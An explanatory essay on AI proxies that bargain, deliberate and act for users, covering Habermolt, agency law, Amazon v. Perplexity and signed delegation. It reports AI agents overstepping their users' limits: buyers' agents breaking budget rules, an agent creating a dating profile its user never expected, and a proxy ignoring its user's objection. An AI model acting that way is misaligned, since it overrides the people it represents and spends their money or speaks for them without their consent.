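Improving the software around the model might help users more than improving the model itself. In Magentic Marketplace, a payment has to identify the exact proposal it accepts, so an agent can't agree to one price and pay another. In Yao and colleagues' game, agents made promises in ordinary conversation, and nothing forced their orders to match. Software also needs to enforce the limits users set. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents sometimes went over budget despite an instruction to reject any such deal. A spending cap on the payment card would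 prevent this.

### Who would end up with the stronger proxy?

If everyone had the same model, its bargaining advantage would largely cancel out. But when some people can afford a better one, Anthropic's results suggest that those with the weaker model would pay a little more and receive a little less on many small deals, and might never find out why. Similar gaps could give some people more influence than others in policy discussions.

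Training could narrow the gap, since Hua and colleagues' small model would be much cheaper to run than the large models it matched. But anyone who can pay for the best model could also train it.

Inequality also comes from differences in skill, not only from differences in money. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to do what one wants, and they found that some kinds of people have more of it than others. Gender and personality helped predict how well someone's agent did, even though the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were reversed when people negotiated with each other directly, so the people who do badly with a proxy may not be those who do badly when bargaining for themselves.

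Shops are likely to have an advantage on every count. They can pay for strong models and hire people to write good instructions, and in Zhu and colleagues' simulations the seller's model mattered most. They also make enough sales to learn from the results. A shop that sells a thousand bikes can try two models and see which earns more, but someone who sells one bike every few years can't tell whether $38 was a good price.

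## Can proxies deliberate and vote for their users?

If a proxy misstates its user's view in a group decision, the mistake affects everyone bound by the decision. It is also harder to notice than selling a bike too cheaply, which loses the user a few dollars and shows up in the price.

Proxies are attractive here because deliberation, in which people discuss a question and give reasons before deciding it, takes a lot of time. Citizens' assemblies bring ordinary people together to deliberate, but they typically have only 50 to 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). An AI mediator can combine the views of many more people, but those people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. On the deliberation site Habermolt, which Low and colleagues described in May 2026, proxies do nearly all of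 this for their users.

### From an interview to a group position

A user can create an agent on Habermolt or connect an OpenClaw agent. The process then runs as follows:

1. **Interview.** The agent chats with the user about their values, asking one question at a time.
2. **Memory.** The agent decides what is worth recording and keeps it in a memory file, which it uses in every deliberation.
3. **Joining.** A heartbeat wakes the agent on a schedule that the user sets. The agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.
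4. **Opinion.** The agent writes two to four sentences giving the user's view.
5. **Candidate statements.** After reading everyone's opinions, an agent may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt if it thinks an important position is missing.
6. **Ranking.** Every agent ranks all the candidate statements, and the software picks a winner by the Schulze method.
7. **Correction.** The user can edit the memory file, the opinion, the ranking or a statement at any time, and the software recalculates the result. A weekly email shows the user one recent action, chosen because another language model rated it the most likely to misrepresent them.

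There are no rounds, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something.

The Schulze method compares the options two at a time. An option that beats each of the others wins, but sometimes there is no such option. Suppose 21 proxies rank three proposals for Ruth's street: closing it to cars, adding speed bumps, and requiring parking permits.

| Number of proxies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
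|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | closure | speed bumps | permits |
| 7 | speed bumps | permits | closure |
| 6 | permits | closure | speed bumps |

Every proposal loses to one of the others. Closure beats speed bumps 14 to 7, speed bumps beat permits 15 to 6, and permits beat closure 13 to 8.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) breaks such circles by also counting indirect victories, which are chains in which each option beats the next. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory. Closure beats speed bumps directly with a strength of 14. Speed bumps beat permits (15) and permits beat closure (13), so the chain from speed bumps to closure has a strength of only 13, and closure ranks above speed bumps. Closure also ranks above permits, because its chain through speed bumps has a strength of 14 and the permits' direct victory only 13. Closure therefore wins, although 13 of the 21 proxies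 prefer permits to closure.

Agents in a forum of language models often write similar statements, which would take votes from one another if each agent picked just one. Schulze proves that the method avoids this problem when every voter ranks the near-copies of an option next to the original.

Late proposals are a problem, however, because the existing agents haven't ranked them. Habermolt inserts each new statement at the median position in those agents' rankings, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting point. With three proposals, the median position is second, so a fourth would enter all 21 rankings above in second place. It would beat closure 13 to 8, speed bumps 14 to 7 and permits 15 to 6, and become the group's position before the other agents had read it. This should matter much less when there are many statements, and agents can rerank the new one when they next wake.

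### Why the opinions were so alike

At the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, by an agent on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent that the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
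| After interviewing the user about the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is".

Homogenisation is the likely cause, and it does not seem to come from a single model. Agents from outside Habermolt can use any model and any instructions, yet their opinions were just as alike. Habermolt's template probably also contributes, since its agents must open with a clear claim and then give the strongest reason.

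The comparison with interviews is weaker evidence because it rests on 33 opinions. People who send their agent to a particular deliberation may also care more about the topic and hold more unusual views. Varied opinions are not necessarily accurate, and Habermolt's users may really agree about some things.

Giving an agent more text about its user did not help. Agents with longer profiles gave opinions that were very slightly more like everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. This may be because, according to research on digital twins, most of what distinguishes one person's answers is specific to the question. A page about Ruth's love of gardening and distrust of big companies gives an agent little basis for predicting her view of speed bumps.

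A simulation by Anthis and colleagues shows that agents can appear to represent people well when they write similar policies for everyone. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing invented people drafted policies for swarms (large groups of AI agents working together). The invented people, also played by a language model, found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups where no agent represented them. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required a human to approve certain actions. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

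If a hundred proxies all lean towards the model's usual answer, the result looks like broad public agreement, even though real people would probably have disagreed more. Adding more proxies makes the agreement look broader but does not correct the lean, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out, as in the earlier example with 101 voters.

### Agreeing on something vague

Even when the opinions are accurate, a group must produce a statement that somebody can use. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. For each agent, a judge chose whether the agent's user was better represented by the tested method's statement or by one that a single model had written from all the opinions. A score of 0.5 means the two statements did equally well. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, giving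 1 to a bare principle and 4 to a statement that a civil servant could use to draft a regulation.

| Method | Representative (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's normal process | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings with a different formula for the winner | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| A single model told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
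| A single model with basic instructions | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement's specificity trades off against how widely people agree with it. Nearly everyone can accept that AI should be transparent, but a statement that names an institution and a deadline gives some people a reason to object.

The size of the trade-off depends on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific statements as far less representative than Habermolt's. The Claude judge rated them as almost as representative (0.87 against 0.93) and nearly twice as actionable, which would make them the better choice for most purposes. No users rated the statements, so it is hard to say which judge was right. The choice of voting formula made little difference with either judge.

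Low and colleagues suggest having a model make the winning statement more specific. The group would then need to rank the new version, because people are likely to disagree about the details.

### How often users corrected their agents

Habermolt relies on users to notice when their agents misrepresent them, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Perhaps the others were satisfied, but many may not have looked, since an agent can join a deliberation that its user has never heard of.

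Some of the few users who complained wanted weaker claims. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and another wanted "always" changed to "generally". Habermolt's instructions probably caused some of these complaints, since they forbid hedging and words such as "however". The rule was meant to stop agents from writing bland summaries of both sides, but many people's real opinions include qualifications. Other users wanted to add a second consideration or simplify the text. One wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying."

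Complaining about a draft did not always fix it. When a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded the point in its new draft but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

A correction usually reached the memory file, so the agent could use it in later opinions, but opinions it had already submitted elsewhere didn't change. If Ruth's agent has made the same mistake in thirty deliberations, she has to find and fix each one herself, so the busiest agents create the most work. Habermolt also doesn't record whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their own mind.

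### Which agents got their way

It is hard to tell whether an agent influenced the result of an open discussion, so Anthis and colleagues used budgets to study "pluralistic agents", their name for proxies that discuss policy. Five agents, each representing one of 368 invented people, divided a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, reduced data collection, and payment for people's data. A separate model, the Policy Writer, drafted the group's budget and revised it during the discussion.

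The researchers ran 5,947 of these deliberations and measured how close each person's preferred budget was to the group's:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

| Priority | Person's budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Surveillance limits | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Less data | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Payment | 10 | 25 | 15 |

The differences add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80 points. The formula halves the total because each point taken from one priority goes to another and would otherwise count twice.

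An agent can score 80 without achieving much, because a group that splits its budget equally will score 80 for this person whether or not anyone speaks for them. A repeat of the experiment using only Google's Gemini models gives a better measure of influence. People's preferred budgets had an average similarity score of 74.99 with their own group's budget and 68.77 with the budgets of other groups on the same topic. Having an agent in the group therefore raised the score by about 6.2 points.

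The repeat also shows how much an agent's behaviour mattered. The first two figures below apply the average effect across the whole range the researchers tested.

| Difference between agents | Extra similarity to the group's budget |
|---|---|
| Told to write 100 words per message, not 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative, not most | about 3.1 points |
| States the person's preferred figures | 2.5 points |
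| Exaggerates those figures | 2.1 points |
| Speaks fifth in each round, not first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model, not least | 1.3 points |
| More analytical | no significant effect |

Long messages alone gave a person more than half the benefit of having an agent. Arguing more logically brought no benefit, even though the procedure is supposed to reward good reasons. Exaggeration worked no better than honesty, and in the main experiment honest figures worked significantly better.

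The main experiment used models from five companies. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large had the least. As in Anthropic's office market, a person with a weaker model could lose out without knowing it.

Much of this may come from how the Policy Writer works. It reads everything and then writes a draft, so an agent that supplies more text, or speaks just before the draft, has an advantage. Organisers could limit message length and rotate the speaking order. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because some people hold firmer views than others and would want their proxy to reflect that. If every user asked for a stubborn proxy, the advantages would largely cancel out and the discussion would be worse.

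An agent can also have too much influence. Jarrett and colleagues consider a representative faithful if it brings about the result the person would have brought about. Suppose Ruth would have written two short messages and then conceded. A proxy that writes a hundred words each time and never concedes may get her a budget she likes better, but it doesn't represent her faithfully, and her neighbours could fairly complain.

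### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them briefly and spoke for them. In the third, an AI interviewed them, read four interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget alone.

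On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated taking part themselves 7.6, having an agent represent them 6.9, and giving input to a single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representation recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness. These percentages show where representation falls between the single AI (0%) and direct participation (100%), not the share of people who were satisfied or found the process fair.

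The percentage depends on the questions used. The advantages in this table are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings varied.

| Measure | Advantage of representation over a single AI | Advantage of taking part over a single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
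| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% appears to come from the questionnaire, the most favourable of the three satisfaction measures. The order of preference was the same on all three. On fairness, the difference between being represented and taking part was small enough to be due to chance.

People who took part themselves talked with four AI agents playing invented characters, not with other humans, and some found it hard to keep up with the agents. A meeting with neighbours might be more rewarding or more unpleasant. The study did not include a discussion among humans, but when asked to compare one with being represented, people split evenly.

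Inaccurate agents do not seem to be why people preferred to take part themselves. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and adjusting for those answers explained almost none of the gap. Some disliked how little they had to do. One wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". Another felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and people with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented. Users may therefore ask for less cooperative behaviour, which gave some agents extra influence in the simulations. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate the system.

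### Proxies for people who would not take part

The best argument for proxies is that they could represent people in decisions that most people ignore. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for how it voted their shares, only 2% of those eligible opted in. The paper suggests that a language model learn each investor's preferences and estimate how likely they are to support each proposal. The fund would weight these estimates by how much money each person has invested.

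Suppose Ruth has $6,000 in a fund and Owen has $4,000, and the model estimates a 70% chance that Ruth supports a proposal and a 20% chance that Owen does. Weighted by their holdings, support is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, a tie. If the fund rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, Ruth counts as a yes and Owen as a no, and support rises to 60%. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open, so this technical choice could decide a close vote.

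They also hope that a proxy could eventually vote as its user would with much more time and knowledge. This would be useful for a 90-page shareholder proposal, but it would make the proxy hard to hold accountable. If Ruth dislikes a vote, she would have to read the 90 pages to find out whether the proxy misunderstood her or correctly predicted that reading them would change her mind.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for lawmaking, where agents could represent people who cannot follow every process that affects them. It adds that much of the benefit might come from agents that only notify people when a relevant law is under discussion. Notifying people is less ambitious than representing them, and a mistake results only in an unnecessary or missed message.

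### Should deliberation change the user's mind?

Enríquez and colleagues object that proxies miss much of the point of deliberation. People learn facts, come to understand their opponents, and become more willing to accept a decision that goes against them by taking part, so an agreement among machines may bring none of these benefits. Enríquez and colleagues would instead use AI to translate, to summarise, and to find agreement among views that people have written themselves. They also worry that people who let a model form their opinions will get worse at forming their own.

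In the experiment with 746 people, participants set their preferred budget before and after each process. Their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent represented them, a small but statistically significant difference. On the face of it, being represented produced 90% as much change.

The true share may be lower, because people often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and the study had no comparison group that was simply asked twice. If answers would have changed by 10 points anyway, taking part added 5.4 points and being represented added 3.9, or 72% as much. The changes in view also aren't necessarily improvements, since people may have learned something or may have drifted towards whatever the AI agents were recommending.

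The conditions also favoured the proxies, because participants had just thought about the topic in an interview and rated the discussion while it was going on. A Habermolt user whose agent joins a deliberation overnight gets no interview and may never read the result. Low and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether deliberation by proxy changes users' minds.

Good arguments pose a further difficulty for proxies. Anthis and colleagues allowed their agents to shift position if someone refuted the person's reasons, as long as they presented the new position as what the person might think. That seems sensible, since a proxy that can't respond to arguments is only casting a vote. But Ruth's proxy could help to close her street because of an argument that Ruth has never heard and might not accept.

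The weight of this objection depends on what people would do without a proxy. The 98% of eligible Vanguard investors who didn't opt in would probably have had no say without one, so they had no deliberation to lose. The neighbours on Ruth's street, however, could simply meet. Proxies would do the most harm if people who now attend such meetings began sending agents instead, and Fulay and colleagues concede that their proposal could make investors less engaged. The experiments with Habermolt and pluralistic agents did not follow people long enough to measure this.

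*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) proposes using digital twins to help political parties reason about their own internal differences, rather than to represent citizens. It cites concerns about privacy, manipulation and the loss of political skills.

A proxy that interviews its user on each topic would partly answer the objection. Enríquez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model asked people to explain the arguments for their own views and added no information of its own. The participants' positions became less extreme, mainly because they had considered other perspectives. An interview like this could make users think and give the proxy something more specific to say. But it takes several minutes per topic, so users could do it only for the few decisions they care about most. For the rest, the proxy would still rely on what it remembers about them.

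## What has a user agreed to when a proxy acts?

In February 2026 the news agency AFP reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun screening potential dates for its user, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California. Luo had told the agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he "wanted to explore its capabilities". It created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site run by Nectar AI where agents look for partners for their users. Luo said in the AFP article, which The Star ran as *Hot bots*, that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

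AFP also examined the site's most popular profiles. The third "most wanted", with nine matches, was "June Wu", whose photos showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. "I feel very vulnerable, because I did not give consent," she told AFP. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her photos, since the site let agents only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, this was ordinary impersonation with a new tool. The student's case is more specific to proxies, because nobody seems to have meant him any harm.

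### Access, instruction and understanding

The student's agent had the technical access to open an account and write a profile. Its instruction, which covered "other platforms", was also broad enough to include a dating site. But the student had not understood what was likely to follow. Someone who gives that instruction in the week that Moltbook becomes famous is probably imagining more forums, not a dating profile with a promise of "a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

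A user cannot consent on behalf of other people. Even if the student had approved every word of his own profile, his approval would not have covered the people whose profiles his agent sorted through. On a site where agents act for both sides, two people could match without either of them knowing. WeChat's Xiaowei addresses part of this problem by asking the user's friend for permission before the two assistants talk.

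David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that when an agent misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether it was badly designed or its user told it to misbehave. In the student's case, the user and the design both contributed, because his instruction was vague and the software let the agent act on its own interpretation instead of asking him.

To be useful, delegated consent would have to be more specific about what the agent may do, where, towards whom, at what cost and until when. The student's instruction left nearly all of this open. Ruth's note from March let her proxy accept dinner invitations but gave no end date. What a user has agreed to can also change later. Since Moltbook can rewrite its agents' routine, a user who joined in January has in effect agreed to whatever the routine contains in June.

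In *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, MacCleery (2026) uses "data betrayal" for the gap between what people believe they are consenting to and what happens to their data. She argues that people who connected OpenClaw to their accounts reasonably chose to use a powerful tool, but did not agree to everything that strangers might do through it. That seems right, though "betrayal" is too strong for the student's case, where the agent more or less followed its instructions.

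### How agency law treats a proxy's promises

Agency law already covers people who act through others. It mainly concerns when a person is bound to a third party by a representative's actions, so it matters more for purchases than for dating profiles. It recognises several ways a person can become bound.

**Actual authority** comes from what the user has told or allowed the agent to do. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that an explicit command or a setting could count as express authority, and that repeatedly letting an agent do a type of task without stepping in could count as implied authority. If Ruth tells her proxy to buy a used bike for up to $100 and it agrees to pay $90, she owes the seller $90.

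**Apparent authority** arises when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has permission because of something the user said or did. Suppose Ruth tells the seller to settle the price with her assistant, but doesn't mention the $100 limit. If the proxy agrees to $120, the seller may be able to hold her to it. The belief has to come from Ruth's own conduct, so the proxy's assurance that it has her permission isn't enough. The rule is hard to apply when the proxy writes all of Ruth's messages, since the seller can't tell which ones she told it to send.

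**Ratification** happens when the user learns of an unauthorised act and accepts it. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* gives an example in which an AI agent buys shares for someone without permission, and that person finds out and keeps the benefit. It also warns that relying on ratification would leave businesses unsure whether a deal stands until the user accepts or rejects it. Ratification requires knowledge, so a user who never checks what a proxy has done does not ratify it by staying silent.

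A purchase can probably be binding even if a software proxy makes it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted and which recognises that automated processes can form agreements. The act also gives some relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine that offers no way to correct the mistake. That would help Ruth if she mistyped an order on a shop's website, but it is less clear that it would help her if her own proxy ordered ten lamps instead of one.

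### Where the analogy fails

*AI agent agency* explains that an agency relationship normally requires the agent's consent, along with the other person's wish to be represented and right to control the agent. Software can't consent in the legal sense. Thomsons' *Agency Reimagined* points out that it also can't owe duties, make contracts in its own name or be sued. If a person buying for Ruth ignored her $100 limit, she could pay the seller and then try to recover the extra $20 from the buyer. She can't recover it from a program, so she has to bear the loss herself or find a company that is responsible for it.

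When a customer complained about wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic Commerce*, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, which left the airline responsible. By the same reasoning, Ruth would be responsible for whatever her proxy told a buyer about her desk. But an airline can test and correct its chatbot, whereas Ruth can't inspect the model she is using, and someone else can update it.

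Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) reads a California statute to mean that people can't escape accountability for an AI system's actions just because it acted autonomously. That makes "the agent did it by itself" a poor defence, but a court would still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the user and how much to the developer.

Several parties may have influenced the same act. *AI Agents are not ready* observes that the law treats each agency relationship as one between two parties, while trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all affect how an AI agent behaves. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer who sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that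 share their revenue, using instructions the user never sees. A user of such an agent has authorised the purchase without knowing how the agent will choose the retailer.

Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to cover these developers. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, also wants duties of care and loyalty, because personal agents could otherwise become "double agents" that covertly work for someone else. He distinguishes an agent's ability to do things from a relationship that entitles it to represent someone. The student's agent could do plenty, but its relationship with the student gave it little right to represent them.

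Scholars disagree about how far the law can solve the problem. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies for unreliable agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that makes decisions quickly and in ways people can't interpret. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose article The Regulatory Review summarises, argue that the technical systems around AI agents can constrain them more strongly than the law constrains people. They also want an agent to describe its plan before acting, so that the user can catch mistakes. These views are partly compatible, since a hard spending cap is more dependable than the threat of a lawsuit, but no existing setting makes a proxy behave reasonably.

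### Whether the platform has to agree too

A user may fully authorise a proxy but want to use it on a platform that forbids proxies. The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

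Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case about Facebook, for the principle that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users consent. The order never took effect because it was on hold during Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

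On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They reasoned that because the user's browser had contacted Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for browsing with AI.

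On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the rest of the case goes back to the district court.

So a user's permission can be enough to keep a developer from violating the hacking law, at least when the user's own device contacts the platform. But the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a shopper who uses Comet might be breaking a contract with Amazon. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees a difficult trade-off. Platforms need some way to keep out hostile traffic, but if every website adds contractual barriers, people could get into legal trouble just by failing to check the terms before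 a visit.

The ruling also depends on technical details that most users never see. OpenClaw can run on a user's own computer, which is the feature of Comet that mattered to the court. A court might rule differently on a proxy that contacts a platform directly from a company's servers. If the user is the one who accesses a site, then the student in some sense accessed MoltMatch without choosing to. The judges said they were not creating general legal rules for AI agents, and they did not decide claims for other kinds of harm.

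The June draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would give users, rather than platforms, the right to decide whether to appoint an agent to manage their interactions, purchases, posts and settings on any platform with more than 50 million US customers. Users could revoke the agent's authority at any time. The agent would have to keep records and could not pass its authority to another company's agent without specific permission. Users could not waive these protections, even by agreeing to terms of service.

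The draft also forbids an agent from acting against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". This fits the student's complaint well, because his agent arguably followed his directions but still acted against his expectations. However, the bill would not cover MoltMatch or Moltbook, because both are far too small. Anyone who runs their own agent would also count as a provider and have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before using it on a large platform, which hobbyists may not welcome.

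Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and it is pending in a Senate committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm says the bill does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. For instance, an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" could book one that costs much more than the user expected.

### Signed permission

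However the legal questions are resolved, a platform needs a way to check what a user has allowed. South and colleagues designed a method for platforms to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it represents and what that person has authorised. The method builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or allow an app to read their calendar.

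To use the scheme, Ruth would sign in with an identity provider such as Google and register her proxy there. She would then sign a delegation token, a file that records what the proxy may do. The proxy would present this token to a platform along with two others.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | the identity provider signs it | who the user is |
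| Agent-ID token | the user registers the agent and controls its keys | which agent it is, and perhaps its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | the user signs it | the agent's permitted scope, when the permission expires and how to check whether the user has revoked it |

The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. If someone attached Ruth's permission to a different agent, or edited her spending limit from $50 to $500, the tokens would fail the platform's checks.

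The scope of a user's permission is harder to record than identity. South and colleagues distinguish the resources an agent may use, such as a particular calendar, from the tasks it may perform, such as arranging a dinner. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about a calendar, but it can't easily judge whether a message to Owen is part of arranging dinner. South and colleagues therefore recommend strict rules for resources, supplemented by plain-language instructions about tasks.

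One proposal is to have a language model turn a user's wishes into formal rules for the user to check. In the proposal's example, someone lets an agent use a project's folders but not the financial ones, and the model works out which folders those are. Users may overlook a subtle error in the translation. Suppose Ruth asks her proxy to keep medical matters from Owen, and the model blocks access to her "Health" calendar. If her hospital appointment is in her main calendar, the rule doesn't protect it.

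Expiry dates would fix the problem with Ruth's old note, since her permission to accept dinners could have ended with her trip. She could also revoke a permission early, but the platform would keep accepting the token until it expired unless it checked for revocation. Revocation can't undo what the proxy has already done, so if the proxy has accepted Owen's invitation, Ruth still has to cancel.

The scheme also poses a privacy risk, because the identity provider could see where each agent signs in and build a profile of its user. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable credentials would reveal less, because an agent can present these signed statements without always going through a central provider.

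Companies have since developed narrower systems for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate agents. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents. A signature for a particular bike at $38 is better evidence of what someone wanted than general permission to shop.

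A proxy can also exceed its spending limit by making purchases at the same time. Suppose Ruth lets her proxy spend $100 a week. It has already spent $70, then tries to make two $25 purchases at once. If the software checks both before recording either, it finds $30 available each time and approves both, for a total of $120. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential for the purchase, so the second request would fail.

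A valid signature shows that someone with the user's key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. It still doesn't show that the user wanted a particular act. The user may not have read the text properly or foreseen what an agent could do under it, or may have changed their mind. If the student had signed a token allowing his agent to "create accounts on social platforms" for a month, MoltMatch could have verified every part of it, and he would have been just as surprised by the result.

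Verifiable permission might even have left him worse off. South and colleagues point out that it reduces the need to rely on apparent authority, since an outsider can check what the agent is allowed to do. This helps the outsider but makes it harder for the user to disown a mistake within the recorded scope.

A signature might not have protected Chong either. In this scheme, an email account may be the only proof of a user's identity, and whoever created "June Wu" could easily have opened one. MoltMatch would have needed to check that the person in the photographs was the account holder.

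### When should a proxy ask?

A proxy can ask the user for approval before each act, work within limits the user set in advance, or leave a record for the user to review afterwards.

| Design | Attention it demands | Harms it can prevent | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | some for every act | any harm the user can recognise from the request | those the user approves without reading |
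| Limits set in advance | most of it at the start, then occasional updates | those that fit a clear rule, such as overspending or joining an unlisted site | unwanted acts within the limits |
| Review afterwards | regular reading of the record | repeated mistakes, and lasting harm from acts that the user can undo | secrets already revealed and messages already read |

A user who has to approve every act may get so many requests that they grant them without reading them properly, a problem South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". As an invented example, suppose Ruth's proxy performs 1,200 acts in a month, of which 12 are mistakes, and each request takes 15 seconds to read. Checking them all would take her five hours. If she reads only half of them properly, she will catch about six of the mistakes.

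Now suppose that limits set in advance allow routine acts and send Ruth only 60 requests, which include eight of the 12 mistakes. She can read all 60 carefully in 15 minutes and catch all eight. She catches more mistakes than before with a twentieth of the effort, but only because the 60 requests included most of them. If they had included just three, she would have caught fewer than before. South and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and recommend clear rules for common situations and requests for approval in rare or sensitive ones.

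One of their suggestions, a policy that requires approval for anything the user has neither allowed nor forbidden, would have suited the student. He could have listed Moltbook as an allowed site, and his agent would have had to ask before joining MoltMatch, even if he hadn't foreseen that it might use a dating site. A single question would probably have been enough. Asking for approval is also worth the interruption when an act is hard to undo, such as a payment.

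Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works best when the user can easily correct them, as with a clumsy forum post. MacCleery calls for plain-language logs of every action, which would make reviewing easier. But logs help only if users read them, and few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents' opinions. The student could have deleted his profile once he found it, though by then other users' agents might already have read it.

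Each design also affects who gets the blame. A company could ask users to approve everything, knowing that they will click through, and then blame them for approving when something goes wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that the law should put less weight on whether a human is nominally involved and more on who delegated authority to the system. Its argument concerns organisations, which can decide what to delegate and set the limits themselves. It is harder to apply to personal proxies, because the user delegates the authority but the developer usually decides which actions need the user's approval.

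## Can one agent manipulate another or draw out its user's secrets?

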